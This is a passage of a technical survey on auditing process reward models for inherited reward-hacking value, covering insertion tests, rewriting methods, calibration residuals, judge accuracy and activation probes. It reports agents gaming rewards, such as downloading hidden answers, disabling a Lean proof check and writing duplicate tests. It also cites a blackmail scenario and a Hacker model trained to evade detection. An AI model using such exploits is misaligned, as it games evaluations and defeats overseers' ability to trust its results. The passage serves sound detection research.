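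Shihab and colleagues measured score inflation and lost correlation separately. Score inflation is the rise in a solution's score after a change that didn't affect its correctness, and they counted how often the rise exceeded 10%. Lost correlation is the drop in the correlation between score and correctness across all solutions. A model can show one without the other. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, while random movements up and down lower the correlation without changing the average score.

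| Model | Correlation before | Lost after restatements | Lost after reordering | Inflated by restatements | Inflated by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

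Confident phrases had less effect. They reduced no model's correlation with correctness by more than 0.020, although they inflated 13.9% of the Qwen model's scores. The RLHFlow model looks robust mainly because its scores correlated little with correctness to begin with. The correlation for a small language model that only judged whether each solution was correct never fell by more than 0.014.

With the Qwen model, adding steps that contribute nothing raised the score by more than 10% in nearly half of the solutions. A tester who inserted a setup action and compared the result with the unchanged trajectory could easily mistake this effect for inherited exploit value. Checking single scores would not reveal the mistake either. Shihab and colleagues tried a detector that flags scores outside the normal range for honest solutions, and it caught essentially none of the changed solutions because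 their scores stayed within that range.

Part of the inflation comes from how the researchers computed a solution's score, which was the average over its steps. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and $m$ inserted steps have an average score of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, the solution's score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{ins}}-\bar r\right),$$

provided the original steps keep their scores. Adding two steps scored 0.9 to eight steps that average 0.7 raises the total score by 0.04. Math-Shepherd scored the restatements slightly below its average, so its mean score fell by 0.027 even as it lost correlation. Averaging would also dilute a setup action's premium. If the model scores the action 0.3 above its control, the average over a 30-step trajectory rises by only 0.01. Testers should therefore compare the scores of the inserted actions themselves.

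Shihab and colleagues also inserted random neutral filler as a control. It lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012, about a tenth of the drop from restatements. They call this drop statistically insignificant, although their interval of ±0.005 excludes zero. They planned a second control, unconstrained random reordering, but report no result for it. Filler and restatements are both harmless additions, yet their effects differed greatly. A control action should therefore match the setup action in length and do the same kind of thing, such as reading a file or writing a test.

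At least two of the five models are foresight models. *Math-Shepherd* trained its model on eventual success, and *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which also tests harmless rewording, describes Skywork's model as estimating the probability of success. It describes Qwen's model as locating the first error. The Math-Shepherd and Skywork models both lost the most correlation when steps changed places. The chance of success may depend on how far a solution has progressed, which would make position informative in training, but two models are too few to establish this. Either way, the setup action and its control should be inserted at the same position.

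In *EST-PRM*, scores change after an insertion although the correct difference is zero, and a test for exploit value has to work against that background. The insertions do not make a later payoff possible, so they are not exploit setups. None of the models was trained on outcomes that included known hacks, and all the tasks are mathematical.

### Natural wording and paired rewriting

A setup action that testers write by hand may differ from anything the agent would write. The foresight model might then score it low because it is unusual, and that low score would hide any inherited exploit value.

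*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) found a similar problem in language models that reason before they act. In scenarios where the models tended to blackmail someone, the researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage it, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts changed the blackmail rate very little. Similar sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The result may not carry over to foresight models, because these models were generating text rather than scoring it, but it suggests that handwritten insertions can produce false null results.

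Testers can avoid writing steps by hand by sampling many possible next steps from the agent at the insertion point. They keep a step that contains the setup action and take a control from the same batch. Rare actions require many samples, about a thousand per usable pair if one sample in a thousand contains the action.

Copying setup actions from recorded hacks takes less work, but the copies can include other text. The agents in Terminal-Wrench hacked because their instructions told them to. A language model then rewrote the agents' messages to remove references to hacking, but Belenky and colleagues flagged 34.3% of the 3,632 rewritten trajectories for still mentioning the instruction to hack. A foresight model could respond to a leftover phrase about adversarial testing rather than to the setup action.

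Another remedy is the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues used on preference reward models, in which a language model writes both members of each pair. For a text $y$ that has some attribute, their method, RATE, estimates the attribute's effect on a reward model $R$ as

$$R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1))-R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)).$$

Here $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is the rewrite without the attribute, and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ restores the attribute. If a text lacks the attribute at first, the rewrites add it and then remove it. In an insertion test, the attribute would be the setup action, and the language model would replace it with a control action and then restore the setup action.

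One of their examples shows what the second rewrite achieves. They added typos only to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be close to zero. One review with typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. As they added more typos across the dataset, the estimates from single rewrites and from plain averages moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near it.

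The correction also matters for real reward models. For several leading ones, plain averages gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than RATE did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a later study of biases in preference models, also used GPT-4o to generate rewrites and re-rewrites.

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if the unintended changes follow the same distribution in both rewrite directions and their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the attribute. Exploit setups could violate both assumptions. A language model may correct typos every time but add a justification only when it writes the suspicious step, or it may refuse to write that step. The foresight model may add more value for a fluent justification when an exploit is available. Comparing the length and tone of rewrites in each direction would reveal some of these problems.

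Testers should also run both rewritten actions to confirm that only one makes the exploit possible. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a similar check for preference reward models. It injects a suspected bias into the worse of two answers, then keeps only the cases where the injection worked and the other answer is still clearly better. Where a single word makes the difference, as nationality did in Loan Applications, testers can change that word instead of rewriting the action.

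RATE also distinguishes an attribute's effect on texts that already have it from its effect on texts that lack it, and the two can differ considerably. Inserting a setup action into honest trajectories measures its effect on trajectories that lack it, while removing it from recorded hacks measures its effect on those that have it. Both tests are worth running because the trajectories of an agent that starts out honest will mostly lack the action early in training, but more will contain it if the agent begins to hack.

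### Later steps and honest uses

When testers want to score a point well after the insertion, they cannot keep the rest of the recorded trajectory, because it may show the agent pushing a box that is no longer there. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) shows how quickly trajectories diverge. The researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. At the next step, it made the same choice as before in only 28% of cases, and the pages it reached shared about half their words with the originals.

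The agent therefore has to continue from the altered state. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA* to test whether language models could diagnose other agents' failures. They replay the recorded actions up to the chosen step and check that every observation matches the record exactly. Then they substitute one action and let the same agent continue, for a total of five runs. As a placebo, they do another five runs with the agent's original action at that step, to account for the effect of restarting and for the agent's chance of succeeding anyway.

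In an insertion test, the control action can replace the original one. If a careful check then scores the finished runs, those scores also give the audited difference in the formula. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gets such differences by forking coding environments at a single step. In one case, an agent's edit contained a typo in an error message and failed the held-out tests, while an alternative edit at the same step led to a patch that passed. The original edit scored −1.

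However, outcomes from reruns are noisy. Canale and Soulis compared 13 models on 62 failed runs, and none of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Measuring the audited difference will usually take far more runs than measuring the model's premium, which takes only one score per action.

The audit is essential when a setup action also has legitimate uses. Agents that are about to cheat may read test files, but software engineers also read them for good reasons. When Belenky and colleagues' detector was given only commands and their output, the hacks it missed consisted mostly of ordinary file exploration that looked identical to legitimate work.

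The audit can also raise the estimate of inherited value. For example, if the setup action is ten copies of one test and the control is ten varied tests, the control is better for honest work, and the audit might value it 0.3 higher. A foresight model that scores both actions equally predicts no increase from the setup action, but its inherited value for that action is 0.3 because it should have scored the action 0.3 below the control.

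### What a null result covers

If the premium is close to the audited difference for every exploit on the list, that result covers only those exploits, with the wordings and hosts tested. The list contains only exploits that somebody noticed, and the model's training outcomes may include others. Each of these would raise the predicted value of its setup action in the same way. Unnoticed exploits may also be harder to catch with an audit.

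Scores can be surprisingly sensitive to wording. Belenky and colleagues changed a single token in a short artificial sequence, and their detector's estimated probability of a hack rose from 0.003 to 0.877. When they had a language model rewrite the reasoning in 30 detected hacks, leaving the commands unchanged, the detector missed seven of them. Their detector has only about 14 million parameters, and a larger foresight model may be more stable. Testers can check this by trying many wordings of each setup action, but an agent in training is likely to try many more.

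Inserting one action at a time also misses exploits that need two or more setup actions if none of them raises the score by itself. Belenky and colleagues note the same limitation of deleting single actions. Testing combinations soon requires many more tests, since 20 candidate setup actions make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, even before testers vary the order, wording or host.

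## Do its predictions match audited outcomes on adversarial cases?

If a foresight model has inherited the value of an exploit, its predictions should exceed the audited outcomes by more at steps that lead to the exploit than at comparable honest steps. Testers can check this on complete trajectories. Inserting setup actions requires a list of known exploits, but an agent's own runs may also contain hacks that nobody thought to insert. The test can use those hacks if the audit recognizes them.

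Published work measures prediction accuracy and audit accuracy separately. Calibration studies compare process reward models' scores with the success rate after each step, on reasoning problems without exploits. Reward-hacking benchmarks measure how often auditors mislabel a run, but they do not include a foresight model.

### Computing the residual

At each step, testers record the model's prediction, giving the model only what the agent had seen and done by then. The residual is the prediction minus the audited value, $V(s,a)-A(s,a)$. The formula for inherited exploit value compares this overestimate between a setup action and its control.

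A single outcome is a poor estimate of the audited value. If the agent succeeds half the time from some step, a correct prediction of 0.5 will be off by 0.5 whether that run succeeds or fails. Researchers studying process reward models therefore sample several continuations from the same step. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 16. With a true success rate of 0.5, an average over 16 runs still has a standard error of 0.125, so testers need many steps as well as many runs.

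Sampling continuations also prevents a selection error. Suppose that from some state an agent succeeds honestly 60% of the time and otherwise hacks, which the audit scores as 0. A model that predicts 0.6 is right. But if testers sort the trajectories by how they ended, the hacked ones have a residual of +0.6 and the honest ones −0.4, and the model appears to have inherited a large exploit value. Testers should instead group steps by what the agent has already done, such as whether it has taken the setup action, and average over every continuation from there.

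Even a correctly measured residual has several causes. Qiao and colleagues split it into the model's error about the policy that generated its training data and the difference in success between that policy and the one now in use. A hackable reward adds a third part. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy behind the training data, $\pi_2$ the policy that completes the audited runs, and $G$ the expected training reward. Then

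$$V-A^{\pi_2}=(V-G^{\pi_1})+(G^{\pi_1}-A^{\pi_1})+(A^{\pi_1}-A^{\pi_2}).$$

The first bracket is fitting error, the second is reward that the audit does not support, and the third is the mismatch between policies. For example, a model might predict 0.85 where the training reward averaged 0.80, and the audited scores are 0.30 for the same policy and 0.20 for a weaker one. The residual of 0.65 then consists of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.10.

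Testers can estimate the middle bracket by scoring the same continuations with both the training reward and the audit. They still need the model's prediction to know whether it learned the exploit. A model that had not learned the exploit would predict about 0.30, and its fitting error of −0.50 would cancel the middle bracket.

The policy mismatch can produce a positive residual by itself. Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model to predict eventual success on problems with images. Its errors centred on zero on familiar problems with a matching policy, but its predictions were too high on average when a weaker two-billion-parameter model completed the solutions.

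### Why an ordinary held-out set is too weak

An ordinary held-out set usually has the same kind of labels as the training set. If those labels come from the training reward, a model that has learned an exploit perfectly will have a residual of zero on examples of that exploit. Relabelling the set with audited outcomes fixes this, but the set may contain hardly any exploits.

In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, the Accio Team (2026) audited Occamy-1.0, a language model trained for long office and coding tasks, and confirmed four hacks in 4,352 trajectories (about 0.09%), all from repeated runs of a single task. The team ran automatic detectors over complete trajectories, reviewed each trajectory in the context of its task, and reviewed anything suspicious a second time. It then compared high-risk judgments with the raw tool calls and the evidence from the evaluator. The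 team confirmed a hack only when it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and it left cases with missing evidence as unknown. Given this strict standard, the true number may be higher.

Suppose a foresight model's predictions are off by 0.05 on the other 4,348 trajectories and by 0.9 on these four hacks. Its average absolute error would be 0.0508. If it were as accurate on the hacks as on the rest, the average would be 0.0500, a difference too small to notice.

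A smaller held-out set might contain no hacks. A random sample of 500 of these trajectories would miss all four hacks about 61% of the time. Holding out a tenth of the tasks instead would be a better test of generalization, but it would miss the one affected task 90% of the time.

### Enrichment and reweighting

Testers therefore have to add exploits deliberately. They can run the agent repeatedly on tasks with known flaws, instruct agents to cheat, or search public records of agent runs. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 31,000 public runs from three benchmarks to build a set of 456 trajectories with human verdicts. The set includes both spontaneous and elicited hacks, and 69% of the trajectories contain at least one. The exploits typically began after some legitimate work, so testers can compare residuals before and after the first suspicious step.

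The best honest cases come from the same tasks as the hacks. In one task from that collection, agents had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. One agent wrote a program that did this from the supplied files. Another found the public repository behind the task, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both received the same reward. A foresight model's residuals on these two runs would be much easier to interpret than its residuals on a hack and an honest run from unrelated tasks.

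Enrichment distorts the overall average, but testers can correct for it. If exploits occur naturally at rate $\rho$, and the average residuals are $\bar e_x$ for exploit cases and $\bar e_h$ for honest ones, the average at natural rates is

$$\rho\,\bar e_x+(1-\rho)\,\bar e_h.$$

If an enriched set contains 200 exploit cases with an average residual of 0.60 and 800 honest cases with an average of 0.02, the plain average is 0.136, which describes neither group. Reweighting by the exploit rate from the Occamy audit gives 0.0205, which is useful for judging the model's everyday accuracy. For inherited exploit value, the relevant comparison is between the exploit average of 0.60 and the honest average of 0.02.

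Reweighting needs a natural rate for each family of exploits that work the same way, such as hardcoding test answers. These rates are hard to estimate. All four Occamy hacks came from one task, so another batch of tasks could easily have contained none or dozens. Elicited hacks may also differ from spontaneous ones in wording and timing, and reweighting cannot account for a family missing from the sample. The natural rate is also specific to the agent that produced the data, and it will rise if a later agent learns to exploit more often.

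### Which errors matter

Testers should keep the sign of each residual, because only overestimates make a setup action look more attractive than it is. They should also check calibration, the agreement between predictions and average outcomes, separately for each family. Suppose a model assigns 0.80 to each of 1,000 steps, of which 900 are honest steps with an audited value of 0.88 and 100 are setup actions with an audited value of 0.08. The audited average is 0.80, so the model looks perfectly calibrated overall even though it overestimates the setup actions by 0.72.

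Expected calibration error, the usual summary, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the actual success rate in each bin. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that a model always predicting the overall success rate has an error of zero, although it cannot distinguish any two cases. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, does penalize such a model.

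The most important quantity for a greedy agent is how often a setup action outranks the best honest alternative from the same state, and neither measure gives this directly. The following made-up example has 20 available actions, all with the same immediate reward.

| Action | Audited value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best honest action | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 18 other honest actions, each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
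| Setup action | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Average absolute error | | 0.031 | 0.100 |
| Greedy agent's choice | | Setup action | Best honest action |

Model A correctly predicts the value of 19 of the 20 actions, and its average error is less than a third of Model B's. But an agent trained on Model A would still take the setup action every time, getting an audited value of 0.20 instead of 0.80. Model B overestimates every action by the same amount, which doesn't change the agent's choice.

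To measure how often such failures occur, testers need many honest actions from each state. With only a few, they may miss the best one and count too many failures. They should also count only cases where the audit ranks the setup action below the honest one.

### Process reward models overestimate without exploits

A positive residual on exploit cases is weak evidence by itself, because process reward models tend to be too optimistic anyway. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured this by having six language models complete partial solutions to math problems and comparing the success rates with a process reward model's scores. They used MATH500, which resembles the training data of the Qwen model in their main results, and AIME, a harder set of competition problems.

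The expected calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500 and between 0.24 and 0.51 on AIME. The worst case was a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME, with a Brier score of 0.414. Park and colleagues also computed a version of the score that counts only overestimates. It was 0.402, so nearly all of the squared error came from overestimates. The Qwen model's training labels do not simply measure eventual success, which could explain some of the gap, but the researchers saw the same overestimation in *Math-Shepherd*'s model, which is a foresight model.

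Later studies found the same pattern. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that uncalibrated models typically overestimate success. Qiao and colleagues tested a standard process reward model on four benchmarks and found an average Brier score of 0.209, of which overestimates accounted for 0.195. Their own method, which combines several predictions and gives more weight to the lower ones, reduced the score to 0.173, but overestimates still accounted for 0.148 of it.

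Process reward models often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones, because even a failed solution often contains many good steps before its first decisive error. An exploit's setup action is also likely to look plausible, so a model could score it too highly without ever having seen the exploit succeed.

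Difficulty is another confounder. In Park and colleagues' data, overestimation was worse on the harder problems, and agents may cheat more often when a task is hard or impossible. If the exploit cases come from harder tasks than the honest cases, difficulty alone will make their residuals larger. Testers should take both kinds of case from the same tasks, or from tasks that agents solve honestly at similar rates.

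Recalibrating the scores may not help. Park and colleagues found that standard methods, which apply one correction to all scores, work well only when a model's errors all go in the same direction. In the example with 1,000 steps scored at 0.80, such a method would change nothing because the average is already correct. Their own method retrains the model's output layer on measured success rates and can correct different kinds of steps differently. On AIME, it reduced the largest calibration error from 0.51 to 0.07. But if the success rates were measured with a hackable reward, it would train the model to predict the exploit's reward more accurately. The rates would have to come from an audit, on a set with enough exploits for the model to learn to distinguish them from real successes.

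Preference reward models are a poor substitute for a calibrated predictor. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* converted one such model's scores into probabilities and found that the model predicted 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47. The model had learned from comparisons between answers, so its training did not require its scores to match success rates.

### How accurate are the audited labels?

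Held-out tests are the simplest audit for programming tasks. In Farquhar and colleagues' Test-driven Development environment, an agent writes its own tests before its code, and its training reward depends mostly on the fraction of those tests the code passes. The researchers also wrote ten to twenty separate tests for each problem and excluded them from the reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the training reward rose while performance on the separate tests stayed poor. The MONA agent did better on the separate tests, although it earned less training reward. A foresight model fitted to the training reward here should therefore greatly overestimate performance on the separate tests, though nobody has reported fitting one.

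The public dataset that Farquhar and colleagues started from contained many incorrect tests, and some problems were so ambiguous that expert programmers could not interpret them. To get a reliable ground truth, the team used a language model to rewrite the problems and generate new tests. If they had kept the faulty tests, honest solutions would have failed the audit. The resulting overestimates on honest cases would have made any exploit effect look smaller.

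Even correct held-out tests miss some bad solutions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and hid up to ten of the tests for each. On the 145 unambiguous problems, seven of Claude Code's solutions passed every visible test without properly solving the problem. One was a clear hack, and the others were heuristics that happened to fit the tests. The hidden tests caught four of the seven, but also rejected two legitimate solutions.

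In the same study, language models did well as judges when they saw the problem and the final code. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 made no errors and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution. GPT-5 made four errors on the nine ambiguous problems, although Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of its disputed verdicts on those problems defensible. The evidence is thin because the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases. Reviewers also did not check every solution that the automatic methods had passed, so any hack that fooled all of them would probably have gone uncounted.

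Judges did much worse in two 2026 benchmarks with longer and more varied hacks. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested models on 517 synthetic coding trajectories that engineers had checked. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 0.45 when it judged one trajectory at a time and 0.63 when it could compare several. F1 penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. Detection also improved when more of the trajectories in a group were benign. A judge's error rate on ordinary runs may therefore not hold for an enriched set, and testers should measure it on the mix they intend to use.

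Zheng and colleagues found that a judge given only the transcript correctly classified 36% of their human-labelled trajectories. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Labelling every run a hack would have been right 69% of the time. Their own system, which also used records from the machines that ran the evaluation, was 96% accurate. Those records include facts that a transcript may omit, such as which files reached the scoring program. In the *EvilGenie* problems, by contrast, the judge could usually see the hack in the submitted code.

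Two judges can make the same mistake when labelling a run. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which offers agents shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two language-model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. Human annotators then labelled 31 cases, mostly difficult ones. In 23 of these, the judges agreed with each other and everyone gave a clear verdict. The humans agreed with the judges in 18 of those 23 cases. Because the cases were mostly difficult, this result does not estimate the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs.

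Human reviewers are slower and sometimes disagree. The engineers who checked Deshpande and colleagues' trajectories had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on whether a hack was present, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For large collections, testers will probably need automatic methods to select cases for human review. If hacks are rare, most flagged runs will then be false alarms. At the rate in the Occamy audit, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of honest runs would flag about 43 of them for every four hacks. Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged runs to estimate how many hacks the judge missed.

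### When the auditor is fooled too

The most damaging label errors occur when the training reward and the audit both score an exploit as a success. The model then predicts success, which matches the audit, so the residual is zero no matter how much exploit value the model has inherited.

In Test-driven Development, this would happen if testers audited solutions by rerunning the agent's own tests. It could also happen with the language model that rates those tests. That model scores each test for validity and correctness, so it could give full marks to ten copies of one correct test. Only tests from another source reveal that the program does not sort anything.

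Independent tests can fail in the same way. The agent that downloaded the telecom answers submitted a correct result, so comparing it with the true answers doesn't reveal the download. In another *BenchShield* case, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. The agent submitted an invalid proof with a setting that turned off the crucial check. A separate verifier rebuilt the whole project from scratch, but it also applied the agent's setting and gave the proof full reward.

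Partial errors shrink the measured effect in a predictable way. Suppose the training reward pays 1 for both hacked and honest completions, and a foresight model predicts 1 for both. With a perfect audit, the residual is 1 for hacks and 0 for honest runs. If the audit accepts a fraction $m$ of the hacks and rejects a fraction $f$ of the honest runs, the measured difference is

$$(1-m)-f.$$

With $m=0.1$ and $f=0.05$, testers would still measure a difference of 0.85. With the error rates of the transcript-only judge in *BenchShield*, they would measure $0.35-0.625=-0.275$, so a model that had fully inherited the exploit would appear to undervalue it. If the audit accepts every hack and makes no other errors, they would measure no difference.

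Testers can estimate $m$ for known exploits by planting some in the audit set without telling the auditors which runs contain them. They should report $m$ separately for each exploit family, because an auditor that catches nearly all edited test files may miss every downloaded answer. Auditors can also combine evidence from different sources, using held-out tests to detect code that does not work and file and network records to trace where a correct answer came from.

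### Keeping audit cases out of training

If developers train the foresight model on the audit cases, it can learn to score those particular setup actions low while still scoring similar ones high. The residuals would then shrink on the test without shrinking as much elsewhere.

Splitting trajectories at random does not prevent this. If developers had assigned a random fifth of the Occamy trajectories to the audit, the four hacks from the single task would have had a 59% chance of ending up on both sides of the split. Developers should instead hold out whole tasks and, where they have enough examples, whole families of exploits. A held-out family tests whether the model overvalues exploits it did not see corrected.

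The Accio Team uses confirmed hacks to improve its automatic detectors. This is sensible for monitoring, but those hacks can no longer be used to measure how many new ones the detectors would miss. The team also warns that selecting training tasks or trajectories by reward can promote exploits as good examples. It describes an impossible task that depended on a broken tool, but that an agent could still sometimes pass by reading the database behind the service. Data selected by reward would contain this exploit more often than the agent's original runs did, so a foresight model trained on that data would learn a higher value for the exploit's first step.

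## Can the model's internals reveal exploit knowledge that its scores do not show?

A probe can sometimes find information about an exploit that barely shows in a foresight model's scores. Testers then have to work out where the information came from and whether the score depends on it. No published study appears to have trained a probe to tell exploit setups from matched controls in a foresight model. The closest experiments used preference reward models, a process reward model, and language models acting as policies.

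A score can hide information because it is a single number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing preference reward models, starts from the formula that many of these models use to compute it:

$$r=w_r^{\top}h+b_r.$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations in the last layer, and $w_r$ and $b_r$ are learned weights. Only the part of $h$ that lies along $w_r$ affects the score. One of the models Nadaf tested has 4,096 activations in this layer, so 4,095 independent directions have no effect on its score. A setup action and its control could differ along any of them and still get the same score.

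Information that the score ignores today could start to affect it if developers refit the model. Testers can also run a working probe on new trajectories, and it may flag setup actions that are missing from their list of exploits.

### Training a probe on matched pairs

Testers can reuse the pairs from the insertion test. They run the foresight model on both copies of each trajectory and record its activations at the last token of the added action, before any later text reveals the outcome. Then they fit a classifier, usually a logistic regression:

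$$P(\text{setup}\mid h)=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. They repeat this at several layers, pick the best layer on one set of pairs and report accuracy on another.

Reading a single token can make a probe highly sensitive to response length. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 paper on detecting hacks in a policy's responses, found this problem in probes on the last token and in probes on an average over tokens. Both became easy to evade as responses grew longer during training. A probe that learned which tokens to weight did not have this problem. Matching setup and control actions in length keeps length sensitivity from affecting the test, but the problem could return when testers apply the probe to other trajectories.

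A probe that separates setup actions from controls may have learned only that one of them mentions a test file. Testers can make the task harder by using the same setup action twice, once with the exploit open and once with it visibly closed. Even then, the probe might detect only the line of text that shows the exploit is closed.

The clean model, which learned from outcomes without exploits, is therefore an important comparison. If a probe works equally well on its activations, the information did not come from exploit payoffs. Testers with many exploits could also train the probe to predict how much exploit reward followed each setup action in the training data. That amount is hard to guess from an action's wording, so a probe on the clean model should predict it poorly.

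### Checks on the probe itself

A probe can fit its training examples perfectly without detecting any exploit knowledge. Three hundred pairs give 600 examples, and with 4,096 activations per example, a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels. Testers should shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and confirm that its accuracy on new pairs falls to chance.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a stricter version for probes of grammatical information. In their control tasks, each word has an arbitrary label, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing the labels. They call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task. In one comparison, a probe on a layer of the language model ELMo was about as accurate as a probe on random representations, but much more selective.

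Testers could build a control task for exploits by giving each exploit an arbitrary label and applying it to every wording of that exploit. High accuracy on new wordings would show that the probe can memorize which exploit is which, but would not prove that it did so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that the best solution to a control task is pure memorization, which can make the task fairly trivial.

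Holding out whole families of exploits is a more direct test, because a probe cannot have memorized a family it never saw. Some loss of accuracy on the held-out families is normal. When *Split Personality Training* (2026) used linear probes to predict whether a language model's responses would pass an assessment, the probes were 88.2% accurate on validation data and 81.0% accurate on held-out topics.

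Finally, testers should train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and splits. If it is as accurate as the probe, the probe has added no evidence about what the foresight model learned from its outcomes. The model may still have learned the exploit's value, because a capable classifier could match the probe's accuracy by detecting from the text that the exploit is available.

### Value signals inside language models

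Language models that solve mathematics problems contain a value signal. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to estimate a model's chance of reaching a correct answer if it continues from its current position under its own policy.

Their value probe is a small two-layer network that reads the activations of one layer. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next. The error at step $t$ is

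$$\delta_t=\gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1}),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor very close to 1. After the last step, the error is the actual reward, 1 or 0, minus the final prediction. Minimizing the squared errors pulls the final prediction towards the outcome and each earlier prediction towards its successor.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the activations, which they call neurons, by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe kept its predictive power with less than 1% of the neurons. Its average AUROC across four models and two benchmarks was a modest 0.67 before the model began its answer. At the end of the answer, the AUROC mostly stayed above 0.8.

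To test whether the model depended on these "value neurons", the researchers set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. They used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems before the change.

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
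| Neurons chosen by a next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

Removing value neurons from layer 2 hardly affected scores on two tests of factual recall. One rose by 3.6 points and the other fell by 3.0. These small changes suggest that the damage was fairly specific to reasoning.

Xu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary rather than conclusive causal evidence. Probes trained on different rollouts might select different neurons, and some of the selected neurons may simply have very large activations. In layer 2, the researchers also removed several kinds of neuron already known to be unusually large or important. Removing the most damaging kind lowered performance by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons.

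The experiment also measured whether the model could solve problems, not whether its estimate of success changed. Removing neurons needed for calculation would lower accuracy even if those neurons had nothing to do with value. Because the recall tests covered only layer 2, they cannot show whether the model otherwise worked normally when removing neurons in layer 5 reduced its accuracy to 1.2%.

The rewards in this study were for correct answers, so the probes found ordinary value rather than exploit value. The top 1% of value neurons in a base language model overlapped far more than chance would predict with those in two versions trained further by reinforcement learning. Some value information therefore existed before that training, which is another reason to compare a foresight model with a clean one when developers build it from a language model.

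Xu and colleagues also built a simple foresight model from a second probe, which predicts how much each paragraph changes the chance of success. When they used it to choose among four candidate continuations, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

### A classifier trained against a policy that searches for exploits

Preference reward models provide more direct evidence that activations can distinguish exploits from genuine responses when scores do not. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems trained against a frozen reward model. The Hacker, a language model, learns to earn high reward without being detected. The Auditor, a small neural network, reads the reward model's penultimate layer and estimates the probability that a response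 is genuine.

The comparison covered 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average confidence that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. GPT-4 is a weaker baseline than a text classifier trained on the same labels, because it worked from a prompt while the Auditor had training examples.

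The labels need scrutiny. Genuine examples are the preferred responses in a human preference dataset, which the researchers checked against task-specific measures. Exploit examples come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring responses may be good. The researchers therefore filter them with the score

$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the Hacker's reward minus the preferred response's reward, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. It is zero if the Hacker's response does not score higher than the preferred one. $C$ is the cosine similarity, in the reward model's activations, between the step from the rejected response to the preferred one and the step from the rejected response to the Hacker's.

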